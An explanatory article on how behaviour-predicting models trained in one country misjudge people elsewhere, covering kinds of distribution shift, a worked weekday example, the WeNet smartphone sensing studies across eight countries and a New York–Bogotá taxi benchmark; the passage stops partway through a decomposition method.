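# When AI Models Trained on One Culture's Daily Life Misjudge People Elsewhere

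## How a model can be right at home and wrong abroad

Many AI systems predict or interpret what people do. A phone app infers from movement and location whether the user is working or eating. A taxi company's software forecasts where passengers will want cars, and a self-driving car estimates whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Developers build such systems from records of past behaviour, and these records seldom cover the world evenly. *JEEM* (2025), a study of image understanding in four Arabic dialects, reviews earlier work that found that models performed unevenly across cultures when recognising objects, guessing where a photograph was taken and answering questions about pictures. Researchers commonly blame training data that over-represent high-income regions, especially Western ones.

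A system trained on one population also learns that population's routines, such as which days offices close, when people eat, and whether drivers stop for someone waiting at a crossing. Its predictions hold up when tested on other people from the same population, because they share those routines. People in another country may have different routines, but the system will keep predicting the ones it learned just as confidently.

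### What counts as a world model

Researchers call the part of a system that makes these predictions a world model, but they disagree about what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus and limits its own definition to the physical world. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) distinguishes world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, from language models, which predict the next piece of text. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much broader definition, covering systems that represent the present state of the world as well as those that forecast its future. It includes language models, video generators and simulations of social life.

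The wide sense suits questions about human behaviour. A world model is then whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what will happen next, and here above all what people will do. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability:

p(next state, next observation, reward | present state, action)

Often the system cannot observe the present state directly and must estimate it from the history of observations and actions, which gives a second formula, q(present state | history). A phone's activity classifier does only this estimation, using readings from the motion sensor and the location service to infer a state such as "at work" or "having lunch". A video simulator predicts what happens next when it generates the next seconds of a street scene, in which pedestrians wait or cross. A language model trains on words, but if a user asks what a family will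 be doing on Friday afternoon, its answer is a forecast about people. All three systems can make errors about when people rest.

### Misspecified, and for whom

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, more data will improve the line's position but won't make it bend. A model is culturally misspecified when it rests on assumptions about behaviour that are true in the training population but false in the population where it is used, so the same software can suit one country and be misspecified for its neighbour.

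Most studies that describe differences as cultural record only the country, so they cannot show that culture is the cause. Suppose that phones in one country register fewer steps at midday than phones in another. People there may be fasting or sitting down to a long family meal, which are cultural practices in the ordinary sense of habits and expectations that members of a group learn from one another. But the midday heat may also keep them indoors, or the streets may lack pavements. Owners with little money may share a handset or leave it on the charger, and the handsets on sale may have cheaper motion sensors. National labour law may fix the lunch break. A dataset that records only the country cannot separate these causes. It also hides the several cultures inside one country and the cultures that cross borders. Researchers need to know the cause because a poor sensor requires recalibration,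 whereas they would need different training data to account for a different mealtime.

*CC-Mediation* (2026) tests language models as mediators in conflicts between people of different cultures. The researchers retrained their models after removing some scenarios from the training data, chosen by country, by the kind of value in dispute or by text template. When values or templates were removed, the two larger models timed their interventions correctly in 95.2% to 97.9% of cases, compared with 98.1% when nothing was removed. When countries were removed, the figure fell to between 79% and 84%, and the judged quality of the mediation also dropped. The researchers conclude that the models depend on country-level cultural context. That is plausible, since physical differences such as sensors and pavements play no part in written scenarios. However, the country test removed 905 scenarios from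 the training data, while the other two removed 330 and 222, so some of the loss may come from having less to learn from.

### Three ways for the data to differ

A model uses inputs x to predict an outcome y. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) say that a shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between training and use, or P_home(x, y) ≠ P_abroad(x, y). Any such difference is commonly called "distribution shift". The joint distribution is the product of P(x) and P(y | x), and the main kinds of shift depend on which of these changes.

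In a covariate shift the inputs change in frequency while the same input still means the same thing:

P_home(x) ≠ P_abroad(x), and P_home(y | x) = P_abroad(y | x)

More people abroad may travel by bus, for example, while the vibration of a bus still indicates a bus ride. A label shift changes how common the outcomes are and leaves their traces alone:

P_home(y) ≠ P_abroad(y), and P_home(x | y) = P_abroad(x | y)

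Fewer people may have jobs, though those who do work leave the same pattern on their phones. Concept shift changes the meaning of the input:

P_home(y | x) ≠ P_abroad(y | x), and P_home(x) = P_abroad(x)

The same phone reading can go with different outcomes in different countries. For example, a quiet phone on a Friday morning may belong to someone at a desk in one country and someone at home in another.

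Authors use these terms differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes label shift as a change in the outcomes while the inputs keep their distribution. If P(y) changes and P(x) does not, P(y | x) must have changed too, so this is what Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which P(x) and P(y | x) change together, as rarer than the others and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Between countries it is probably the normal case, because people who travel differently also tend to keep different hours. The definition of concept shift in *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) allows for this case, since it does not require the inputs to stay fixed. With taxi records from New York and Bogotá, a later case, researchers can measure the two changes separately.

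A remedy for one kind of shift can be useless against another. Under covariate shift, developers can give each home example a weight of P_abroad(x) / P_home(x), so that inputs more common abroad than at home count for more. Kimura and colleagues restate the proof that the weighted error at home then converges to the true error abroad. Developers need no record of outcomes from the new country to use this method. But the proof assumes that P(y | x) is the same in both places. Under concept shift it differs, and no weighting by inputs can correct for that.

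### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Many studies of behaviour instead report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the outcome occurred than to a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike with accuracy, a model cannot score well just by always predicting the more common outcome.

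Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether they are realistic probabilities or whether the cut-off for "yes" is sensible. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a medical classifier that had a respectable accuracy (0.89) and AUROC (0.77) for men with a high body-mass index, but a sensitivity of only 0.10, so it caught about one in ten of the cases it was meant to detect.

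### A model that knows only the weekday

In an invented example, a model predicts from the day of the week alone whether a person is at work at 11:00. In the home country, the chance of being at work then is 0.8 from Monday to Friday and 0.1 on Saturday and Sunday, so the model predicts "at work" for the first five days and "not at work" for the other two. The second country has the same working habits, but its weekend is Friday and Saturday.

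| Day | Prediction | At work, home | Prediction right, home | At work, abroad | Prediction right, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | at work | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Friday | at work | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Saturday | not at work | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Sunday | not at work | 10% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Whole week | | 60% | 82.9% | 60% | 62.9% |

At home the accuracy is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9) / 7, or 82.9%. Abroad it is (4 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 7, or 62.9%, barely better than the 60% from predicting "at work" every day. If the model's scores are the home probabilities, its AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.59. The entire drop in accuracy comes from Friday and Sunday, and the model is as accurate as before on the other five days.

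An engineer watching the deployed system would see little evidence of the error. Fridays make up a seventh of the week in both countries, so a monitor that compares incoming data with training data would detect no change. The model still predicts five "at work" days and two "not at work" days a week. The overall share of people at work is also the same 60%, so an official employment figure would not reveal the error.

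Methods that estimate accuracy without knowing the outcomes do no better. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(y | x) stays the same. Here every weight P_abroad(x) / P_home(x) equals one, and the reweighted estimate for the second country is 82.9%. An estimate based on the model's confidence is also 82.9%, and both are twenty points too high.

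*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) shows this blindness on a larger scale, using 1,370,742 American loans issued between 2008 and 2018. The study trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors over the later years, none of which used the record of who had defaulted. It then reversed that record for a growing fraction of the loans, from 3% in the first monitored year to 25% in the last six. No reading on any monitor changed. A statistic computed only from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, so the result holds for any monitor of this type, however elaborate.

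A second trial in the same study is closer to what happens when a system is used in a new country, where the inputs usually change too. Adding noise to three of the inputs moved the monitors' readings. Adding the same noise and also reversing up to 20% of the outcomes moved them by exactly the same amount. So the monitors may well raise an alarm in the new country, but they will raise the same alarm for a harmless change in the inputs as for one that comes with false predictions. All four monitors also triggered on the unaltered data every year from 2012 onwards, as the population of borrowers changed.

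A developer who collects outcomes can still miss the problem by looking only at overall accuracy. Suppose a pooled test set draws 95% of its cases from the home country and 5% from the second. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 82.9 + 0.05 × 62.9, or 81.9%, which is only one point below the home country's figure and could easily be mistaken for noise. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) explains that accuracy over a full sample is a weighted average in which the largest groups dominate. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that industry leaderboards rarely publish results broken down by group.

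Pooling the training data in the same proportions would not fix the model either. The estimated chance of being at work on a Friday would fall from 0.8 to 0.765, so the model would still predict "at work". The Friday prediction would change only if the second country supplied more than 43% of the data, and the Sunday prediction only above 57%. Each change would make that day's prediction wrong for the home country. The model is misspecified in the strict statistical sense, because a single set of probabilities, one for each day of the week, can describe either country alone but not both.

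The error is easy to see when the results are split by country and day. Ten Friday observations from different weeks would almost be enough to confirm it, because a model that was really right 80% of the time would get at most one of the ten right only about four times in a million. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* warns that a subgroup of thirty respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction. That warning is sound for differences of a few points but too strict for an error this large and concentrated. It is harder to think of splitting the results by weekday, and a developer who has never lived with a different weekend may not do so. Real calendars are also more complicated than this example, as the evidence on weekends and Ramadan will show.

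### Equal scores, different models

A second model instead uses whether the date is an official rest day in the country where the phone is. In an ordinary week at home, it makes the same predictions as the weekday model every day. Abroad, it is right 82.9% of the time. The concept shift disappears because a rest day means the same thing in both countries. Whether concept shift occurs therefore depends on which inputs the developer chose to record.

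No test on ordinary weeks at home, however large, can separate a model that relies on the weekday from one that relies on the local calendar. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and use. If the weekday is the only input, the mismatch is structural, and every retrained copy of the model will fail abroad in the same way. If the developer supplies both the weekday and the local calendar, training may settle on either, depending on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the process, and copies with identical scores at home may make different predictions abroad.

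The simplest demonstration uses an epidemic simulated from the forecasting model's own equations, so misspecification cannot cause any failure. Early case counts determine only the net growth rate. Many combinations of transmission rate and length of illness fit those counts equally well, but some predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

In a genetic study, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from British health data, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied widely on subjects classed as non-British. A predictor's rank on British subjects was only weakly correlated with its rank on non-British subjects (0.135), so picking the one that performed best on British subjects was a poor way to choose one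 for the other population. Eye pressure is a biological trait, so the experiment shows how a procedure can fail to transfer but provides little evidence about customs.

Their hospital study does involve daily routine. The team trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients at American veterans' hospitals. On the standard test, the versions scored within about two points of one another, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of precision and recall. Most patients have the relevant blood test in the morning as part of a routine panel, and those who need closer watching have extra tests at other hours, so the hour of a test is a clue to how worried the staff are. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records, performance fell and the versions' scores varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random starting values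 reversed their decisions for largely different patients. All the versions had learned something about the ward's timetable, some far more than others, but the standard test scores did not show which had learned more.

Models can disagree in this way even when the population stays the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models of similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the cases.

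Underspecification is easier to repair than a structural mismatch. If several models are equally good at home, a developer can use an added requirement to choose among them without losing accuracy there. In a preliminary trial, D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamps from the kidney model's inputs, and it did just as well on the original test. Home data can also help a developer choose between the two models of the working week, because they include public holidays that fall on a Monday, when the weekday model predicts that people are at work and the calendar model predicts that they are not.

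## Phones that infer activity, mood and company in eight countries

Phone data from different countries differ in many ways at once, including how researchers collected them. A fair comparison therefore needs the same app and the same questions everywhere, in the same season. WeNet, an EU-funded project, collected such data in the autumn of 2020 from students at eight universities in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. Researchers have since used the data to infer what students were doing, what mood they were in and whether they were alone.

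### One protocol at eight universities

*DiversityOne* (Busso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the public release of the data, which covers 782 students over four weeks and includes 26 kinds of sensor data and more than 350,000 self-reports. Outside researchers could request access from April 2025, according to the website of a research contest built on the data (DataScientia, *DiversityOne Open Challenge at UbiComp/ISWC 2025*, 2025). Project members had already published their own studies, each on a slightly different subset of the students.

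*Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers wrote to more than 20,000 students. Of these, 13,398 filled in a first questionnaire. To join the phone study, students had to own a suitable Android phone and agree to share its data. The app then sent a short diary form every 30 to 60 minutes, about 20 times a day. Students picked their current activity from 34 options, their location from 26 and their company from eight, and marked their mood on a five-point scale. In the background the app logged steps, location, nearby WiFi and Bluetooth devices, screen use, notifications and the time spent in each category of app. An Italian student who completed at least 85% of the forms earned 20 euros.

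Students' habits are a poor guide to a whole nation's. Meegahapola and colleagues describe a study in which Muller and colleagues predicted depression from location data within the United States. A method that reached an AUROC of 0.82 among students reached only 0.57 in a nationwide sample, so performance can fall as much between social groups as between countries. The London university in the WeNet data also has many international students, whose routines may not be British.

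The pandemic narrowed the data further, because most of the students were studying from home, where location and movement sensors record little and differences in commuting or eating out were unlikely to appear. The data also can't be used to test how a model performs where the weekend includes Friday or many people fast for a month, because Sunday is a day of rest in all eight countries and none has a Muslim majority.

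### Three ways to train and two ways to test

For each diary entry, the researchers summarised the surrounding sensor readings in about 100 numbers, or features, such as the count of nearby WiFi devices or the seconds spent in music apps. They used a 20-minute window for activities and a 10-minute window for mood and company. A model then predicted the diary answer from these features. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, usually gave the best results.

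The studies compare three kinds of model. A country-specific model is trained and tested on people from one country. A country-agnostic model is trained on one or more countries and tested on another. If it is trained on every country except the test country, the test is called leave-one-country-out. A multi-country model is trained and tested on pooled data from all the countries.

A model can be tested on new people or on people whose data it has already trained on. In a population-level test, nobody in the test data appears in the training data, as when someone has just installed the app. A partially personalised model trains on some of the test person's own diary entries, and researchers test it on the rest. Both approaches can be used with a model from another country. For example, an Italian model can learn from part of a Mongolian student's diary before its test in Mongolia. The studies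 still call this model country-agnostic, although its training data now include local records.

### Twelve activities in five countries

Assi, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing*, used about 216,000 diary entries from 637 students in Italy, Mongolia, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Paraguay. They reduced the 34 activities to 12: sleeping, studying, eating, watching something, online communication, attending class, working, resting, reading, walking, sport and shopping. They dropped some categories because they were vague, such as "hobbies", and others because they had too few entries in at least one country. Excluding the latter makes the models easier to compare, but it also removes any pastime that is common in one country and rare in another, so the test leaves out some of the differences most likely to cause errors.

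The researchers ranked features by F-value to see which ones marked each activity. A feature's F-value is high when its average during the activity is far from its average at other times, relative to the usual spread. The top features for walking were similar in every country because the phone's step and motion detectors pick it up directly. Time in health and fitness apps was the strongest sign of sport in Italy, the United Kingdom and Denmark, but it was missing from the top three in Mongolia and Paraguay, where the leading features were the time of day and the strength of nearby WiFi signals. Entertainment apps marked "watching something" in the three European countries but not in Mongolia or Paraguay. Italians ate later than people in the other countries, and dinner in Mongolia peaked before 6 p.m.

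Money may explain some of this better than custom does. Assi and colleagues point out that streaming costs more where internet access is expensive, that students may watch on another screen, and that fitness apps often accompany wearable devices, which richer people are more likely to buy.

The fitness apps also show why the kinds of shift are hard to separate. If fewer Mongolians open such an app, the input's frequency has changed, which is a covariate shift. But the meaning of a closed app changes too. It is evidence against sport where most runners log their runs, but nearly uninformative where few do. An F-value mixes these two effects, while the diversity scores in the taxi study separate them.

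In the study's best-known result, partially personalised models trained in a single country scored between 0.79 (Mongolia) and 0.89 (Denmark). The multi-country model scored 0.71, although it had more data than any of them. Assi and colleagues suggest that pooling blurs differences in behaviour between countries. They advise developers to recruit a reasonable number of people in several countries instead of a large sample in one.

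### New users at home and abroad

The scores change substantially for people the model has never seen. The table compares each country's own model with one trained on the other four countries.

| Test country | Students | Own model, new people | Other four countries, new people | Own model, partly personalised | Other four countries, partly personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 259 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
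| Mongolia | 224 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| United Kingdom | 86 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Paraguay | 42 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Denmark | 26 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

When a model is tested on people it wasn't trained on, training it in their own country raises its score by less than 0.01 on average. The four-country model matches the local one in the United Kingdom and Paraguay and beats it in Denmark. A model trained only on Italians does even better in Denmark, scoring 0.69 to the Danish model's 0.61. It also scores 0.67 in the United Kingdom and 0.62 in both Mongolia and Paraguay, and it equals or beats the local model in every country where the researchers tested it.

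Assi and colleagues stress that the Italian model does better in Europe than in Mongolia or Paraguay, and they attribute this to differences between distant countries. The local scores suggest a less dramatic explanation, since the Italian model would have worked at least as well for a new user in Ulaanbaatar as the Mongolian one. A large foreign sample was more useful than a tiny local one. Italy supplied 259 students, while the Danish model was trained on about 18 and tested on the other eight.

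The test included eight Danes, so any of these comparisons could change if other students had taken part. The published error margins don't reflect this uncertainty. For random forests tested on new people from the same country as the training data, Assi and colleagues report standard deviations of at most 0.006 across ten repeated runs. A second method, AdaBoost, gave the same score to three decimals in all ten runs, which would be very unlikely if each run used different people. The margins therefore seem to measure random variation in training and leave out the much larger effect of which students signed up.

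The gap in the table appears only with personalisation, and most of it probably comes from differences in the amount of data. For the leave-one-country-out test, the researchers cut every country to the size of the smallest, about 7,000 diary entries. Denmark and Paraguay lost almost no entries, while the United Kingdom kept about a third, Mongolia 11% and Italy 6%. The personalised scores fall short of the home model by 0.03 in Denmark, 0.04 in Paraguay, 0.10 in the United Kingdom, 0.12 in Mongolia and 0.16 in Italy, so the countries that lost the most entries also show the largest gaps. Assi and colleagues acknowledge that the cut could explain the low scores in Italy and Mongolia. If so, the best estimate of the harm done by foreign data is the gap of 0.03 or 0.04 in Denmark and Paraguay, which kept nearly all their entries.

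Downsampling can't explain the pooled model's 0.71, because that model trained on the full data. A version trained on equal amounts from each country scored 0.68, which is 0.03 lower. The five home models average 0.85 when weighted by number of entries. Oddly, a forest given the same Italian diaries plus those of other countries loses 0.14, even though features such as altitude and signal strength ought to let its trees treat at least some countries separately. Differences in behaviour may be part of the reason, but in studies of mood and company on largely the same students, pooling barely reduced performance.

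### Mood

Meegahapola and colleagues studied mood in all eight countries, using 329,974 self-reports from 678 students. In the simpler of their two tasks, the model classified moods as negative or positive, with neutral counted as positive.

The models failed in every country when tested on people who weren't in the training data. Country-specific models averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.41 in Denmark to 0.62 in Mexico, where there were only 20 students. Models trained on seven countries and tested in the eighth scored between 0.41 and 0.56. The researchers correctly conclude that mood models do not generalise well to new countries, but the models also generalise poorly to new people in the same country, so these scores don't show whether crossing a border makes any difference.

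Partial personalisation raised the country-specific scores to between 0.78 and 0.98, with an average of 0.85. The multi-country model reached 0.83. Models trained in one foreign country and then partially personalised averaged only 0.66 to 0.73.

This last gap may reflect national habits, since both kinds of model had seen the test person's own diary. But the compatriots' data had no predictive value by themselves (the score was 0.51), so it is unclear why they would help so much once personal data are added. They may help the model interpret the personal entries. Or a mass of foreign entries may outweigh the personal ones during training, in which case the gap would have more to do with how the data were mixed than with culture.

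The diaries do show that the same circumstance can go with different moods in different countries. British students were alone in 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones. In China and Denmark, students were alone more often in positive reports than in negative ones, so a model that had learned the British pattern would shift its predictions in the wrong direction there. Cycling was among the better signs of a positive mood in Denmark, and Meegahapola and colleagues note that people in Aalborg cycle routinely, while people in Ulaanbaatar may cycle only for exercise.

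The mood labels may also mean different things in different countries. "Very positive" was the most common answer in China, while students in the other seven countries most often chose "positive". The Chinese students may have been happier, or they may have used the scale differently. If students in one country tend to mark "neutral" on a bad day and students in another mark "negative", the same phone readings and the same feelings would carry opposite labels in the two-class task. This would be concept shift, even though the students differ only in how they use the scale. Researchers would need a second measure of mood, or interviews about what each point on the scale means to students, because more sensor data would not help.

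### Alone or in company

In *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data*, Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez (2024) studied whether a phone's owner was physically alone, in the same five countries as the activity study. They kept the 453 of 581 students who had sent at least 100 reports and had given each answer, alone or not alone, at least six times. Students reported being alone 69% of the time in the United Kingdom, 65% in Italy and 25% in Mongolia, where they were with their families in more than 60% of reports.

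Here country mattered even when models were tested on people they had never seen. On new Mongolians, the Mongolian model had an AUROC of 0.76, while the best foreign model, the Italian one, had 0.58. The standard deviations, about 0.05, are too small to account for the difference. Mäder and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Mongolians spend little time alone. But that can't lower an AUROC by itself. If people were alone less often but the phone data for each situation looked the same, the model would separate the two just as well. So the phone data recorded in company must differ too. This is plausible, since "not alone" usually means at home with relatives in Mongolia and more often means with a partner in Denmark or Britain.

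Students may live with their parents because of custom, but also because of rent, distance from the university or a pandemic that had closed the campus. Sensors also differed. About 60% of the Mongolian sensor data were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates, so a model trained elsewhere received many estimated readings. The model trained in Mongolia did well with the same gaps, which shows that the remaining data held useful information. But it could also learn from the gaps, because the researchers gave each model markers for missing sensors.

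The multi-country model scored an AUROC of 0.68 on new people, close to most of the country-specific models, and Mäder and colleagues conclude that a general model may be enough. But that score doesn't establish that the model can tell when a given student is alone. A rule that ranks each report only by its country's overall share of time alone, with Britain first and Mongolia last, would score about 0.69 on the numbers of reports they give. The multi-country model did not receive the country as an input, but it could have inferred the country from missing sensors and altitude. Country-specific models cannot benefit from differences between countries, because the rule would score exactly 0.5 within any one country, so the two kinds of model's scores measure different things.

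Partial personalisation raised the multi-country score to 0.95, and the country-specific models came within about 0.03 of that. Only the first half of each student's reports went into training, so the models were tested on later reports. The mood study instead split each person's entries by mood label, regardless of date. A test entry could therefore fall between two training entries from the same afternoon, when mood, location and WiFi had barely changed, which may have inflated the mood scores. The result for company shows that personalisation can produce a large gain even when training and test entries don't overlap in time.

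The gain may still come less from detecting a person's current situation than from recognising the person. Suppose half the students are alone in 90% of their reports and the other half in 10%. A model that identifies only which half a student belongs to would reach an AUROC of 0.90 across all reports. An app that silences notifications when its user is in company has to detect changes in that user's situation, so the useful figure would be an AUROC calculated for each student and then averaged.

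### Whether nearby countries are easier

The three studies seem to disagree about whether models work better in countries closer to where they were trained. Assi and colleagues found that European models did better elsewhere in Europe than outside it. Meegahapola and colleagues found the same for mood after partial personalisation. Their Italian model scored 0.76 in Denmark and 0.78 in the United Kingdom, and its next-best result was 0.70 in India. Mäder and colleagues found no such pattern.

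Much of the disagreement disappears in the results for individual models. In the study of company, too, the Italian model did better in the United Kingdom (0.62) and Denmark (0.60) than in Mongolia (0.58) or Paraguay (0.54). The British and Danish models did not follow this pattern. The British model, for example, scored 0.62 in Paraguay and 0.54 in Denmark. The three European models averaged 0.57 in other European countries and 0.56 outside Europe, a trivial difference given standard deviations of up to 0.11 in these tests.

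Mood models work better in nearby countries only after personalisation. Among new people, the Italian model scored 0.45 in Denmark and the British one 0.43, both worse than guessing. Meegahapola and colleagues also trained one model for each continent. After partial personalisation, the European model reached 0.89, better than the Italian and Danish models in their own countries. The Asian model, trained on data from China, India and Mongolia, reached 0.79, well below the 0.85 that Mongolia's own model scored. If anything helped in Europe, it was probably similar phones, apps or student life, which geographic distance reflects poorly, but three European universities are too few to tell which.

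The studies share students, an app and several researchers, so their agreement does not count as replication. Khwaja and colleagues provide an independent comparison, having inferred personality from the phones of 166 people in the United Kingdom, Spain, Colombia, Peru and Chile. Meegahapola and colleagues report that country-specific models did best for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and Mäder and colleagues put the improvement over a multi-country model at 3% to 7%. Personality hardly changes over a few weeks, so training a model on a person's own result would give it the answer, and the improvement must therefore come from people new to the model. The improvement is modest, and Assi and colleagues cite the same study as showing that personality models perform well in new countries.

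### Personalisation and its price

In all three WeNet studies, adapting models to the individual helped more than adapting them to the country. In the activity study, partial personalisation raised the home models' scores by 0.22 on average, while a home training set added less than 0.01 for new people. For a developer entering a new country, this suggests adapting the model to each user before building a separate national one.

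But users have to supply the data for a personalised model. The median student in the study of company sent about 200 reports in Denmark and 800 in Italy, and half of each student's reports went into training, so a typical user would have to answer the same form between 100 and 400 times. The students were offered prizes for answering, which ordinary customers would not be. Mäder and colleagues propose that a health app should keep the feature switched off until it has adapted to the user. This avoids wrong advice in the first weeks, but people who soon tire of the forms would never get the feature. The personalised models were also tested on data from the same four weeks as their training data. Nobody in these studies checked whether a model fitted to a student in November still worked after the examinations, or when the campus reopened.

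Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, try to adapt to the country without asking anything of the new user. Their system, FedFAP, uses federated learning, in which several parties train one model without handing over their raw data. Each country trains a copy on its own diaries and sends only the model's weights to a central server. The server averages them in proportion to the amount of data:

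w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k are the weights from country k, n_k is its number of reports and n is the total across countries. The countries receive the average and train again. FedFAP averages only the part of the model that uses sensors available in every country. Each country keeps its own second part, which uses the other sensors that work there, and its own final layer, which combines the two parts. Each country can therefore use sensors that other countries lack.

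FedFAP separated positive, neutral and negative moods with an AUROC of 0.744 on people who were not in its training data, whereas Meegahapola and colleagues' models had performed close to chance. Its scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.88 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom, but were about 0.65 in Denmark and 0.52 in China. Kalpande and colleagues attribute the low score in China to the removal of 17 features with too many missing values. Most of the centralised models they tried, which pooled all the data in one place, scored below 0.60.

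The improvement is large enough to raise some doubt. The study excluded Italy and Mongolia, which had supplied 74% of the mood reports in the earlier work, because their sensor data was missing or damaged. The remaining six countries include 167 students, so each test in Denmark, India or Mexico uses three or four people. The researchers also chose the type of network, the averaging method and the amount of training by comparing scores on the same held-out students, which tends to inflate the score of the chosen combination. That score was still rising when training stopped, from 0.603 after 10 rounds of averaging to 0.684 after 20 and 0.744 after 50, but the two rival federated methods ran for at most 20 rounds.

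The way the study held out students could matter more. It divides them into five groups and holds out each in turn, giving five splits of training and test data. For one of the rival methods, Kalpande and colleagues say that each country trained on all five splits before returning a single model to the server. If FedFAP's shared part was trained the same way, students held out in one split would have influenced it through the other four, and more rounds would raise scores whether or not the model had learned anything general. The rival method itself did not benefit from this arrangement, so this may not be the explanation. Repeating the study with one group of students excluded from all training would show whether it is.

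The centralised models could use only the sensors that all six countries had in common, while FedFAP could use local ones too. FedFAP's advantage may therefore come mostly from the extra sensors rather than from cooperation between countries. Comparing it with a model trained in one country alone, with every sensor available there, would separate the two explanations, but the published baselines all combine data or weights from several countries.

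Even if the score holds up, FedFAP does not solve the problem of a country that has supplied no data. All six countries in the test took part in the training. A seventh country could receive the shared part of the model, but there would be no data to train the local part and the final layer until students there had filled in diaries.

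## Taxi trips in New York and Bogotá: finding which difference causes the error

The phone studies measured how much accuracy a model lost in another country. They could not show how much of the loss came from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. Developers can repair only covariate shift by reweighting the training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured the two effects separately in five collections of records, three of them from a US Census Bureau survey. Their benchmark, WhyShift, includes a test in which a model trained on taxi trips in New York predicts trips in Bogotá.

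### An imported model and a local one

The taxi model predicts whether a ride will last more than 30 minutes, using seven features that describe location and time. The data include 1,458,646 trips from New York, of which Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 for training, and 3,063 trips from Bogotá. Their main method was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. After training on the New York sample, the model correctly classified 86.5% of other New York trips and 73.0% of Bogotá trips.

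This drop doesn't prove that the model is wrong for Bogotá, since trips there may be harder for any model to predict. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the imported model with the best model of the same type trained on local data:

relative regret = (error of the imported model abroad / error of the best local model) − 1

A relative regret of zero means that local training would not improve the model. In Bogotá the imported XGBoost model was wrong on 27.0% of trips and the local one on 15.0%, so the relative regret is 27.0 / 15.0 − 1 = 0.80, meaning the imported model made 80% more mistakes. When Liu and colleagues moved models between groups defined by sex and race in standard American datasets, the relative regret was small.

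The taxi figure depends heavily on the method, however. Calculating it for six common methods from the published accuracies gives very different results:

| Method | New York model in New York | New York model in Bogotá | Bogotá model in Bogotá | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 83.6% | 73.7% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Random forest | 85.8% | 73.4% | 76.1% | 11% |
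| Neural network | 84.5% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 17% |
| XGBoost | 86.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 80% |
| LightGBM | 86.4% | 72.7% | 86.3% | 99% |

The imported models all perform about equally well in Bogotá, but the local ones differ by more than ten points. LightGBM and XGBoost, which work in much the same way, give similar results. If those results are right, long trips in Bogotá follow a different pattern from New York's that is nearly as predictable. If the other four methods are closer to the truth, location and time predict trip length less well in Bogotá, and local training would help little. There are too few Bogotá data to be sure which is true. Only about 610 trips were left for validation, and the researchers used them to choose among 200 settings for each method, which inflates the scores, though probably not by ten points.

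### Splitting the drop into parts

To find out which kind of shift caused the drop, Liu and colleagues used a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that outcomes for the same input can be compared only where that input occurs in both places. They define a shared mix of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common both at home (P) and abroad (Q):

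s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x at home and R_Q(x) its error rate on the same input abroad. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

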